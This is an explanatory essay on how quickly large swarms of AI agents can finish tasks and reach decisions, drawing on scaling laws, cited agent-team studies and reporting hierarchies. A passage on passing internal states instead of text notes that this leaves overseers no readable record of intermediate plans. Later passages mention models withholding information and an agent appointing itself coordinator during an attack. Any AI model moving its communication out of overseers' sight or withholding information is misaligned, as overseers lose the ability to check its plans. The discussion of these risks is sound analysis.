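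The newsletter Understanding AI reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30 when they had two hours to work, but the smaller groups caught up when they had longer. Drawing on wider evidence, the futurist Ramez Naam similarly argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents solves many problems faster but does much less to make harder problems solvable.

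There is some evidence against this. Understanding AI also describes a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley in which teams beat individual agents on certain benchmarks, even when the individuals had plenty of time. On one task, only the team ever finished, so there is no single-agent completion time from which to calculate a speed-up.

### The stepping-on-toes parameter

Economists who study research rarely have a list of steps to work from. They describe the diminishing returns from adding people with a single number, λ (lambda), which they call the "stepping on toes" parameter:

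*effective labour = N^λ*

If λ is 1, a thousand researchers get a thousand times as much done as one, and if it is 0, they get no more done than one. In between, each additional person helps, but by less than the one before, for instance because people duplicate one another's work. AI agents can have the same problem. Epoch AI's *why future ai agents will be trained to work together* notes that instances working in parallel often have to coordinate to avoid interfering with each other's work.

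Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimated in 2026 that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's highest setting, ultra, coordinates several agents in parallel. Understanding AI quotes Ord as saying that his estimate is "very much in line with estimates from economists" for human teams.

For λ = 0.6, the calculation is

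*1,000^0.6 = 10^1.8 ≈ 63*

*10,000^0.6 = 10^2.4 ≈ 251*

A thousand agents therefore count as about 63. Ten thousand, roughly the number OpenAI ran on a famous mathematics problem in 2026, count as about 251. Ten times as many agents do only four times as much, and doubling the effective labour takes about 3.2 times as many agents. The result is sensitive to λ:

| λ | 1,000 agents count as | 10,000 agents count as |
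|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 63 | 251 |
| 0.7 | 126 | 631 |

Ord's range is only a rough guide to decision time. He was asking whether swarms could contribute to an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs better AI in an ever faster loop. The value of λ depends on what counts as output, so a value that fits research progress or test scores may not fit the time a swarm needs to finish one task. Understanding AI expects that λ could rise as companies get better at training agents to work together, and suggests that it may already be higher for AI research, where agents can check their progress along the way.

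Some forecasters assume much higher values. According to Naam, in an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, so λ is 1. Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.4. Naam thinks experiments with groups of agents support far smaller gains, at least on hard problems.

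### Why the two curves disagree

Amdahl's law and the stepping-on-toes formula give similar answers for about a hundred instances, but very different ones for thousands:

| Instances | Speed-up by Amdahl's law (5% serial) | Effective labour (λ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 15.8 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 63 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 251 |

The curves cross at about 114 instances. Below that number, Amdahl's law gives a higher speedup because it assumes that instances never duplicate work or get in each other's way. Above it, the stepping-on-toes formula gives a higher speedup because it has no upper limit. For a thousand instances, the formula gives a speedup of 63, which would finish the whole task in 1.6 hours. This is impossible because the task contains 5 hours of serial work.

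The formula makes more sense for a whole field of research, where a newcomer who cannot help with one project can start another. It describes how much a group produces in a year, while Amdahl's law describes how soon a single task will finish. But even a whole field may be unable to use unlimited labour. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a forecast of technological progress must account for both the amount of research effort available and how quickly technology improves people's ability to use growing amounts of effort in parallel.

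For a single task, an estimator can combine the two by applying λ only to the parallel part. In the running example, this gives

*time with 1,000 instances = 5 + 95 ÷ 63 ≈ 6.5 hours*

Over Ord's whole range, the answer runs from 5.8 to 8 hours. With 10,000 instances and λ = 0.6 it is 5.4 hours.

But a λ estimated from real swarms already includes some of the time that agents lose to messages, waiting and duplicated work. Anyone who uses it and then adds that time separately will count it twice. The running example adds that time separately, so its starting point remains 5.1 hours.

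### Checking the serial share

An error in the 5% figure matters more in a large group. With 10 instances, a serial share of 10% instead of 5% lengthens the task from 14.5 to 19 hours. With 1,000 instances, the time almost doubles, from 5.1 to 10.1 hours. Serial work is easy to overlook. It may come from a file that only one agent can edit at a time, or a result that every agent needs before continuing.

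The best check is to run the task with a small group and work backwards. Amdahl's law can be rearranged to give the serial share that a measured speed-up *S* implies:

*implied serial share = (1 ÷ S − 1 ÷ N) ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ N)*

Suppose 10 instances take 19 hours instead of the expected 14.5. The speed-up is 100 ÷ 19 = 5.3, and the implied serial share is (0.19 − 0.1) ÷ 0.9 = 10%, twice the original guess.

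A larger trial can then separate serial work from overhead. If 10% of the work is serial, 100 instances should take 10.9 hours. If they take 14, the implied serial share has risen to 13%. The serial work itself does not grow with the number of instances, so the increase probably comes from overhead, such as the time the orchestrator spends reading results. If so, a forecast for 1,000 instances that used a fixed 13% would be too optimistic.

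Activity records give a quicker but rougher indication. A group of 10 should spend 69% of its time on the task if 5% of the work is serial, but only 53% if 10% is. If instances sit idle for half of a small trial, that suggests the serial share is higher than guessed, although stragglers can also cause idle time.

The same formula can be used to check roughly whether a 5% serial share is realistic for current swarms. If Moonshot's swarm used all 100 subagents on WideSearch, its speed-up of 3 to 4.5 implies a serial share of 21 to 33%, including overhead. If it used only 10, the share was 14 to 26%. The share could have been as low as 5% only if the swarm used about five subagents or fewer. So 5% is probably optimistic for a swarm like Moonshot's, even on a task that is easy to divide.

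## Adding the time spent on communication

The 5.1 hours in the running example don't include the time the thousand instances need to communicate with one another. Software managers learned in the 1960s that leaving out communication time can make an estimate much too low.

### Brooks's law

In the mid-1960s Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360, the operating system for a family of IBM computers. More than a thousand people worked on it at its peak. IBM delivered it late, it needed more memory than planned, and it cost several times the estimate. Brooks drew on the experience in his essay collection *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), which includes the lesson programmers now call Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

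The title of Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* refers to the habit of measuring work in man-months, as if twelve people could do in one month what one person does in twelve. Brooks thought this held only for work that needs no communication, such as reaping wheat. On a software project, newcomers need training, somebody has to divide the work again, and everyone has more colleagues to talk to. In his example, a late team takes on two people and an experienced member spends a month training them, which uses three man-months that nobody had planned for.

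The number of colleagues matters because a group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, each of which may need to talk. Ten workers form 45 pairs, while a thousand form 499,500, which is 11,100 times as many.

Data on human teams give some support to the idea. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), a replication study, reports that Gote and colleagues (2022) compared team size with several measures of developer productivity in a very large set of projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found a negative relationship in every case. This finding is weaker than Brooks's law, because a large team can still finish before a small one even if each member produces less.

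### What carries over to copies of one model

Copies of a model start with the original's knowledge, so they need no training, but they do need context: the instructions, the relevant files and any decisions the other copies have already made. An orchestrator that writes 50 tokens per second would take about 7 minutes to write a 20,000-token briefing, which a thousand instances can then read at the same time.

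If the same orchestrator wrote separate 1,000-token instructions for each of the thousand instances, the writing would take five and a half hours, longer than all the serial work in the running example.

Brooks's other causes still apply. Someone has to redivide the work when instances join halfway through, and the instances have to keep one another informed.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested the idea on agents. Groups of 1 to 32 agents, all running on a Kimi model, built eight web applications such as an online shop and a library system. As the groups grew, the number of tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, while the total number of tokens rose throughout.

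Tokens per agent is an odd measure of efficiency, because it can fall even when the group is wasting more. But the turning point matters, because if 16 agents use more tokens each than 8 do, doubling the group more than doubles the total tokens used for the same application. Wu and colleagues didn't report completion times or quality for this test, so we can't tell whether the larger groups finished later, as Brooks would have predicted.

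### Gunther's universal scalability law

Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, proposed a formula that allows for such a reversal. He calls it the universal scalability law:

*S(N) = N ÷ (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))*

If *a* and *b* are both zero, *N* instances work *N* times as fast as one. The number *a* stands for contention, the time instances lose waiting for something that only one of them can use at a time, such as a file or an orchestrator. If *b* is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with *a* as the serial fraction.

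The number *b* represents the time spent keeping workers consistent with one another. Workers who change things in parallel have to update one another, and in the worst case each has to update every other, so *b* multiplies *N*(*N* − 1), the number of pairs counted in both directions. As workers are added, the time spent on these updates eventually makes the speed-up fall, while contention alone would only make it level off.

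The formula is easier to interpret as clock time. Dividing the time *T* that one instance needs by the speed-up gives

*time with N instances = a × T + (1 − a) × T ÷ N + b × T × (N − 1)*

The first two terms are the serial and parallel work, as before. The last term grows by *b* × *T* with every instance added. With *a* = 0.05, *b* = 0.0001 and *T* = 100 hours, each additional instance adds 0.01 hours, or 36 seconds, of communication time for the whole group.

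| Instances | Time without communication | Time with communication | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 hours | 14.6 hours | 6.9 |
| 97 | 6.0 hours | 6.9 hours | 14.4 |
| 500 | 5.2 hours | 10.2 hours | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 hours | 15.1 hours | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 hours | 105 hours | 0.95 |

Adding an instance helps only if it saves more than 36 seconds (0.01 hours) of parallel work. With *N* instances already working, one more saves about 95 ÷ *N*² hours, which falls to 0.01 hours when *N* is about 97. In general, the best group size is the square root of (1 − *a*) ÷ *b*. A thousand instances take 15.1 hours, more than twice as long as 97, and ten thousand would take longer than one instance alone.

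These values of *b* and *a* are invented, and the result depends heavily on *b*. If *b* were ten times smaller, a thousand instances would finish in 6.1 hours, and the best size would be about 308. If *b* were ten times larger, they would take 105 hours, and the best size would be 31.

A trial with ten instances is too small to show which value is right, because communication adds only 5 minutes to a 14.5-hour job and the ordinary variation between runs would hide it. With a hundred instances, communication adds an hour to a 6-hour job, which is easy to see. An operator who plans to use a thousand instances should therefore measure a group of about a hundred first.

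Published results for such large groups deserve some suspicion. *Reasoning-Aware Prompt Orchestration* (Dhrif, 2025) claims nearly linear scaling up to 500 agents. But its tests used conversations generated from templates, and the computing time it reports for them is 40 times what the listed hardware and hours imply.

### How many colleagues an agent talks to

At 50 tokens per second, an instance can write 1,800 tokens, or about 1,350 words, in 36 seconds. The 15.1 hours therefore apply to a population in which every instance writes a separate message of that length to each of the other 999 instances. A sensible operator would not set up communication this way, because each instance has less than 6 minutes of parallel work to report on. If each instance wrote to only ten others, the messages would take 6 minutes instead of ten hours.

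So the estimate depends on whether each agent communicates with more of the other agents as the group grows. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded every message and most file operations in 1,902 runs in which copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on small programming tasks. In one task, each agent held part of a specification, and the team had to combine the parts. Teams of two sent an average of 6 messages per run, teams of four sent 29, and teams of eight sent 71.

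This is close to the growth that Brooks's count of pairs would suggest, but much of it came from agents contacting each other for the first time. The number of messages per pair, counted in each direction, fell from about three in teams of two to 1.3 in teams of eight. The specification had only four parts, so four agents in an eight-agent team held none of it. Those four sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything in it.

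In another task, a chain of sixteen processing steps, the number of messages stopped growing with team size. Teams of eight and teams of sixteen both sent about 47 messages per run. The larger teams sent fewer messages to individuals and more broadcasts, which go to everyone at once. Destefanis and Aste conclude that at this size, adding agents no longer adds messages.

That seems too optimistic, because each broadcast goes to every teammate. In teams of eight, about 35 individual messages and 12 broadcasts made about 120 deliveries. In teams of sixteen, about 12 individual messages and 34 broadcasts made about 520. The amount of writing stayed the same, but the amount of reading could have more than quadrupled. Broadcasting still saves clock time, since models read much faster than they write.

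Shared files work similarly, because an agent writes a file once and any number of others can read it. When Destefanis and Aste required teams of eight to coordinate through files, the teams wrote about 42% fewer tokens on the task with the divided specification. On a chain of steps, where agents already passed their results along in files, the same rule made them write about 10% more.

Sharing files can still use many tokens if every agent receives a fresh copy of every document at every step. *Token Coherence* (2026) adapts a method that computer processors use when several of them keep copies of the same data. When one agent changes a document, the others learn only that their copy is out of date, and they fetch the new version when they next need it. This saved 84 to 95% of the tokens in four simulated workloads. In Gunther's formula, a saving like this would reduce *b*.

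### The Princeton experiments

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time agents save by working together. The Princeton-led group gave teams of one to five agents three programming projects: a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data and a program that draws vector graphics. Each team ran on a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

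Each project consisted of 20 small functions, and the researchers varied how many depended on one another. In the highly parallel version, 18 were independent. The mixed version had a chain of 10 functions, each needing the one before it, and the highly serial version had a chain of 16. The researchers counted 90%, 50% and 20% of the work in these versions as parallel. By Amdahl's law, five agents could then be at most 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times as fast as one.

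The agents worked in rounds. At the start of each round, every agent saw a list of the twenty subtasks with their owners and status, and then all the agents acted at the same time. In one experiment, a program had assigned the subtasks in advance, giving each chain to a single agent. In the other, the agents chose subtasks for themselves and discussed who would do what. The researchers ran every combination five times.

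When work was assigned in advance, the results followed the pattern Amdahl's law predicts. Highly parallel projects gained the most from additional agents, and highly serial ones gained almost nothing. Even on the highly parallel projects, teams stayed significantly below the law's limit, with a typical speed-up of 2.19. The shortfall came mainly from GPT-5.2 and Gemini. Claude's results, taken alone, did not differ significantly from the limit.

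Teams that organised themselves did much worse:

| Median result | Preassigned | Self-organised |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Wait for the slowest agent, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |
| Token multiple minus speed-up | 0.02 | 1.17 |

A speed-up of 0.88 means that the typical self-organised team took about 14% longer than one agent would have. Gunther's law allows a speed-up below 1, unlike Amdahl's. If a team of five had this result on a half-serial project, *b* would be about 0.13, over a thousand times the value in the running example. That value shouldn't be applied to a 100-hour task, because *b* measures the delay relative to the length of the task. Writing twenty small functions is a short task, so even brief discussions add a large fraction to the total time.

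Some of the lost time went into repairing damage. Agents edited the same file at the same time, replaced files that a teammate had finished, or started a function before the one it depended on existed. In one run, three agents claimed the same number-formatting function. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three.

Agents also talked when they had nothing to do. In one Gemini run, 45% of the replies contributed nothing, including an offer to "stand by and cheer them on". A Claude agent waiting for another to finish sent the same status message in 13 consecutive rounds.

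All this used tokens. The last row of the table shows a team's token use minus its speed, both as multiples of a single agent's, so a team that used three times the tokens to go twice as fast would score 1. Overall, preassigned teams' speed-up roughly matched their increase in token use, but on highly serial projects they used 5.8 times the tokens on average for a speed-up of 1.13. In self-organised teams, token use grew with team size but the speed-up did not.

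The researchers acknowledge that they fixed the dependencies in advance, whereas real teams often discover them as they work, and that they used only copies of the same model. They leave testing Gunther's law for later work, and five agents would be too few to show where a curve like the one in the running example turns down.

Other features of the set-up affect the comparison. A program divided the work before timing began, so the 1.36 does not include the time an orchestrator would need to plan the division. The agents themselves reported when a subtask was complete, and nobody independently checked that the finished code passed its tests. The researchers repeated runs that took too many rounds and left out those that still failed. This happened only with self-organised teams, 91 times in all, so the true gap is probably larger than the published one. On the other hand, none of these three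 models is among the newest, and developers have started to train models specifically to work in groups, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5.

### Stragglers

The one advantage of self-organised teams was that they waited less for their slowest member. When one agent stalled, a faster one could pick up the next unclaimed subtask, whereas in a preassigned team each subtask stayed with the agent it was assigned to. Within preassigned teams, the wait was longer on mixed and serial projects than on parallel ones. The wait grew with team size in both kinds of team.

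Stragglers delay larger groups more often because each additional member could be the one that is late. Suppose each instance in the running example has a 1% chance of getting stuck and taking an hour to do its 5.7 minutes of parallel work. The chance that at least one gets stuck is about 10% with ten instances and 63% with a hundred, and it is almost certain with a thousand. The thousand instances will therefore nearly always take 6 hours instead of 5.1.

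Mieczkowski and colleagues point to a remedy from MapReduce, a system for processing data on many machines. MapReduce gives late tasks to additional machines and accepts whichever result arrives first. If the operator in the example starts a second copy of every task that has run for 10 minutes, about ten tasks will need one. Each copy has a 99% chance of finishing on time, so the parallel work finishes within 16 minutes in about nine runs out of ten.

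Running a second copy of a slow agent helps only if the delay is due to chance. If the agent is slow because its part of the work is harder than expected, the second copy will probably be slow too, and the operator has to split that part further or accept the delay.

### Why text is a slow channel

When one agent sends another a message in text, the sender writes it token by token and the recipient then reads it. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of alternatives to text, estimates that reading takes about as much computation as writing. But reading takes far less time, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished message in parallel.

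Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, timed an exchange between two very small models. One wrote an 80-token analysis of a multiple-choice question, and the other read it and answered. The exchange took 1,596 milliseconds on average, including 1,312 to write the analysis. The second model read 332 tokens in 32 milliseconds, about 170 times as fast per token as the first model wrote.

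A text message may also leave out information. Before a model chooses a token, its internal state reflects the alternatives and how likely each one was, but a recipient that sees only the words can't tell how close the sender came to writing something else. The chosen token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while Liu puts the raw capacity of the internal state behind it at more than 40,000 bits. This comparison exaggerates the loss, since much of that capacity may hold nothing useful and a message usually has many tokens.

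Reading is quick, but everything an agent reads takes up room in its context. If each of the thousand instances broadcast a single report of 1,800 tokens, writing it would take 36 seconds instead of ten hours. Reading the other 999 reports would take half an hour even at a slow 1,000 tokens per second. But those reports would total 1.8 million tokens, 14 times what fits in a 128,000-token context. Somebody would therefore have to write summaries for the instances to read instead.

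A long context also adds to the work of every later step. In the eight-agent teams that Destefanis and Aste studied, most of the tokens the models processed were earlier context, reprocessed on every turn. On the task with the divided specification, this came to about 10.5 million tokens per run.

Long contexts don't explain all the problems of larger groups. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports tests that kept context length fixed as the number of agents grew. Accuracy on abstract algebra questions rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, but still fell to 65% with eight. The paper attributes the fall to coordination overhead. The percentages would fit a test of only 51 questions, in which case the drop is four questions, so this is weak evidence on its own.

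### Passing internal states instead

Agents can avoid much of the writing by passing on part of their internal state. As a language model reads, it calculates a set of numbers for each token and stores them in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to process the token again. An agent that receives another agent's cache can continue almost as if it had read the same material itself.

Different models store their numbers in different forms, so Fu and colleagues trained a small network to translate one model's cache for another. In the multiple-choice test, translating and merging the cache took 90 milliseconds, while writing text took 1,312. This cut the whole exchange from 1,596 milliseconds to 445, and the answers were slightly more accurate than with text. Across their tests, they report an average speed-up of 2.5 times.

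Fu and colleagues' method works between pairs of models, and they describe extending it to many different models as an open problem. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) point out in *Latent Cache Flow* that the method also requires both models to be looking at the same text, whereas agents that work on different things have different contexts. Their version sends a summary of only what the recipient doesn't already have. In early experiments with differing contexts, it was 8.5 times as fast as text. In separate tests where both models looked at the same text, a 13-megabyte translator could be more accurate than the 956-megabyte one that Fu and colleagues used.

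Copies of one model don't need a translator, because their internal states have the same form. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Smieszek and Ge, 2026) tested this with models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. Four agents worked in sequence as planner, critic, refiner and judge, and only the judge wrote text. The others reasoned for a fixed number of internal steps and passed on their internal states. These teams were 1.16 to 2.78 times as fast as teams that exchanged text, and wrote 53 to 80% fewer tokens.

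A single agent was often faster than either kind of team. On 100 medical exam questions, the 9-billion-parameter model took 1,779 seconds alone, 3,878 as a team that used text and 2,437 as a team that passed internal states. All three setups answered 88 or 89 questions correctly. Agents that take turns can't save time by dividing the work, so the comparison mostly shows how much overhead remains when they pass internal states instead of text.

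Internal states also take up far more space than text. In another test by Liao and colleagues, which used a 4-billion-parameter model, the state for about 1,000 tokens took up 150 megabytes, compared with about 4 kilobytes for the same amount of text. An ordinary connection of one gigabit per second can send the state in 1.2 seconds, while a typical model needs 20 seconds to write 1,000 tokens. But an instance that kept such a state from each of 999 others would need 150 gigabytes of memory.

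Researchers are therefore looking for parts of the transmitted state they can leave out. When Liao and colleagues dropped about a tenth of it, accuracy stayed within one percentage point on five benchmarks but fell by six points on a sixth, a programming test. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a method that sends only one layer's state.

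In the running example, a channel 2.5 times as fast would cut the delay per colleague from 36 seconds to about 14. A thousand instances that all kept in touch with one another would then finish in 9.1 hours instead of 15.1. Keeping ordinary text but limiting each instance to twenty contacts would reduce the total further, to 5.3 hours.

### What a human reader loses

Messages in text also serve as a record that people can search and check. Liu calls this the decisive advantage of text and considers it essential for debugging and safety reviews. An internal state is a long list of numbers that nobody can read without special tools. In Liao and colleagues' teams, the planner, critic and refiner left no written messages, so anyone asking why the judge gave a certain answer could consult only the judge's own text.

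Fu and colleagues mention the same property as a possible benefit, because agents could work together without exposing private information in text. An operator could ask agents to summarize in writing what they passed on, but writing the summary would use up some of the time saved, and it might leave out what an overseer needed to see.

Liu describes a compromise in which agents use internal states to communicate with each other and text for final answers and anything else that people need to check. An overseer may need text more for the intermediate messages than for the final answer, because a group can settle on a plan in those messages long before it writes the answer, and people get less warning if they can't read them.

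For now, the technique is available mainly to those with access to the model's internals, such as the company that runs the model or anyone with a copy of an open model. Customers who use a commercial model over the internet normally receive only text.

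## Choosing who reports to whom

If each instance in the running example keeps in touch with only a few others, the population spends minutes rather than hours on messages. But a thousand instances still produce a thousand results, and the population can't commit to an action until someone has combined them. Combining them can take an hour or more than a day, depending on who does it.

Suppose each instance finishes its parallel work by writing a 1,800-token report, and the recipient needs 2 minutes to handle it. Reading the report would take about two seconds. At 50 tokens per second, the remaining time is enough to write almost 6,000 tokens of checks, comparisons and notes.

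*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a post on Google's research blog, describes the basic ways to organise a group of agents. Independent agents work without contact, and their results are combined only at the end. A centralised group works under one orchestrator. In a decentralised group, peers talk to one another directly until they agree. A hierarchy adds managers to a centralised group. Each manager combines the results of a few agents and reports to a manager or orchestrator above it.

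| Structure for 1,000 instances | Reports delivered | Delay at 2 minutes per report | What fails first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent workers | 1,000, to a program that only collects them | almost none | Nobody notices errors, contradictions or repeated work |
| One orchestrator | 1,000 | 33 hours | The orchestrator runs out of time and context |
| Peers who all read one another | 999,000 | 33 hours | Every instance runs out of time and context |
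| Hierarchy with three levels of ten | 1,110 | 1 hour | Summaries leave out something important |

The independent workers look fastest only because nobody has read their reports yet. The peers are no slower than the single orchestrator, since they all read at the same time, but they do a thousand times as much reading and may still disagree at the end. In *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, an article from Stanford University's AI institute, computer scientist Diyi Yang says that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when just two of them share work.

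### How a reporting tree saves time

One orchestrator needs 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, to read all 1,000 reports. In a tree with three levels, 100 managers read and summarize ten reports each, ten higher managers read and summarize ten of those summaries each, and one orchestrator reads the last ten. Each level takes 20 minutes, so the whole tree takes an hour. Any instance that has finished its own work can become a manager, so the managers don't have to be additional instances.

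If the 5 hours of serial work don't already include this reading, the population's decision time rises from 5.1 hours to 6.1 with the tree, or to 38.4 with the lone orchestrator. Instructions can travel down the same tree. One orchestrator would take five and a half hours to write a thousand separate instructions, but if the orchestrator and every manager write ten each, the process takes 10 minutes.

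Other trees are possible:

| Reports per manager | Levels | Managers, including the top | Reading time | With 5 extra minutes per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | about 1,000 | 40 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 4 | 5 | about 340 | 40 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 10 | 3 | 111 | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| 32 | 2 | 33 | 128 minutes | 138 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 33 hours | 33 hours |

The 5 extra minutes cover writing a summary and waiting for the slowest member of the group. With them included, a tree with four reports per manager is the fastest in the table, but one with ten is only 10 minutes slower and needs a third as many managers. The exact number of reports per manager has little effect on speed as long as it is small.

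The economist Roy Radner worked out the fastest possible arrangement in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993). He treated managers as adding machines that work in parallel. A company has *N* numbers to add up and *P* managers. In each step, a manager can add one number to its running total, and passing a total to another manager takes no time. The minimum delay, in steps, is

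*minimum delay = ⌊N ÷ P⌋ + ⌈log₂(P + N mod P)⌉*

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, and *N* mod *P* is the remainder when you divide *N* by *P*. The first part of the formula is the time the managers need to add up equal shares of the numbers. The second part is the time they need to merge their totals and any leftover numbers in pairs, which halves the number of totals with each step.

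With eight numbers and four managers, each manager first adds two numbers, which takes two steps. In the third step, two of the managers each add one of the other two's totals to their own. In the fourth, one of those two adds the other's total. This matches the formula, 8 ÷ 4 + log₂ 4 = 2 + 2 = 4. One manager working alone would need eight steps.

The three-level tree has 111 managers for 1,000 reports. 1,000 divided by 111 is 9 with a remainder of 1, and log₂ 112 rounds up to 7, so the minimum is 16 steps. At 2 minutes per step, this takes 32 minutes, about half as long as the three-level tree takes. That tree is slower because its top eleven managers are idle while the other hundred read. In Radner's arrangement, every manager starts on the original reports, and some later report directly to a manager several levels up.

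With 500 managers the minimum falls to 11 steps, or 22 minutes, and adding more managers cannot reduce it. But the delay grows very slowly with the number of reports. With enough managers, a million reports would need only 21 steps.

Addition is unusually easy for a hierarchy because the total is the same in any order and nothing gets lost between levels. Summarizing reports, however, does lose information. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a crucial detail, that detail reaches the top 81% of the time in the three-level tree, where it passes through two summaries, but only 39% of the time in the ten-level tree, where it passes through nine. This is a good reason to prefer fewer levels, even if they take a few minutes longer.

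### Deciding what each team does

A tree also relies on the teams being able to mostly ignore one another. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) calls systems with this property nearly decomposable. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out quickly between the cubicles in a room but slowly between rooms. Over a few minutes, the other rooms barely affect a room's temperature, and over a longer period only their average temperatures affect it.

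When a task is nearly decomposable, each instance can write mainly to its own team, because teammates affect one another constantly and other teams need only an occasional summary.

If the work doesn't divide this way, the tree causes long delays. A question from one instance to another in a distant branch passes through five managers, which takes 10 minutes at 2 minutes each. If every instance has one question for a randomly chosen colleague, about 900 of the 1,000 questions have to pass through the orchestrator at the top, which needs 30 hours to deal with them. Operators can avoid this by letting instances in different teams write to each other directly, though this means more messages.

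Simon gave another argument for building things in parts. In his story, one watchmaker assembles a thousand pieces in a single run, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever the telephone interrupts him. A second watchmaker makes subassemblies of ten pieces, then puts ten of those together, and so on, so he loses at most ten pieces of work to an interruption. With a 1% chance of interruption at each piece, Simon estimated that the first watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long per watch, though an exact calculation gives about 2,000. Agents also crash or lose their place, and much less work is lost if their team can finish and save its part separately.

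Specialisation also affects the choice of teams. In *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1994), Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont model workers who process one kind of information faster the more of it they handle. But when each worker knows only one kind, somebody has to spend time combining the pieces. If a specialist needs 50 minutes for a document that takes a generalist an hour, and a manager needs 2 minutes to take in the specialist's report, specialising saves 8 minutes per document. If the manager needed more than 10 minutes, one generalist would be faster. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that the efficient network is typically a hierarchy in which other people's information passes through one hub.

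Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) models a different use of managers, in which workers learn to solve common problems and pass only the rare ones upward. Every question takes some of a manager's time, whether or not the manager knows the answer. When communication gets easier, workers learn less and ask more. When knowledge gets easier to acquire, they solve more problems themselves.

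In the running example, suppose one instance in ten has a problem it cannot solve, and each level of managers solves nine-tenths of the problems it receives. The 100 managers at the bottom get one question each on average, the ten above them get one each, and the orchestrator gets one. A problem that goes all the way up takes about 6 minutes, unless several arrive at once. Having managers answer only these questions is far quicker than having them read everything. But it only works if instances know when they are stuck, because an instance that is confidently wrong will not ask, and its manager will not find out.

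### Managers that are copies

These theories are about people, and some of their assumptions do not hold for copies of an AI model. Human managers are expensive and take years to train, so a company wants few of them. An operator can turn a hundred instances of a model into managers within seconds, so it can choose the reporting tree that produces decisions fastest, even if it needs many managers.

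A human manager also depends on what subordinates choose to report, whereas an agent with access to another agent's full record can check it when a summary looks doubtful. Checking takes time, but it makes the loss of information in summaries less serious than in the 90% example.

Other differences make hierarchies less useful. A model's parameters don't change as it works, so copies can specialise only through what is in their contexts. Passing a hard problem up to a manager helps only if the manager is a stronger model or has more time or a wider view of the task. If the manager is a copy of its subordinate, it may also overlook the subordinate's mistakes.

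*More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, a study of eight widely used language models, found that the more capable ones were not reliably more cooperative, even when helping had no downside for them and their instructions told them to help. So having no careers or salaries to protect doesn't guarantee that copies will cooperate better than people. A reporting tree can be fast and still produce the wrong decision if some of its members withhold information.

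Nor does an operator always get to choose the structure. During the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents appointed itself coordinator.

### The Google and MIT study

Researchers at Google and MIT have compared small versions of these structures under controlled conditions. They released the study as a preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which they later revised and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026).

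The study covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a structure and a benchmark. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone, as three independent agents, as three agents under an orchestrator, as three peers who debated for three rounds, and in a "hybrid" that combined an orchestrator with some contact between peers. Prompts, tools and the total computing budget stayed the same, so the members of a team had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself.

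| Benchmark | One agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | +81% (orchestrator) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | +9% (peers) | −35% (independent) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | +6% (peers) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% (orchestrator) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
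| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

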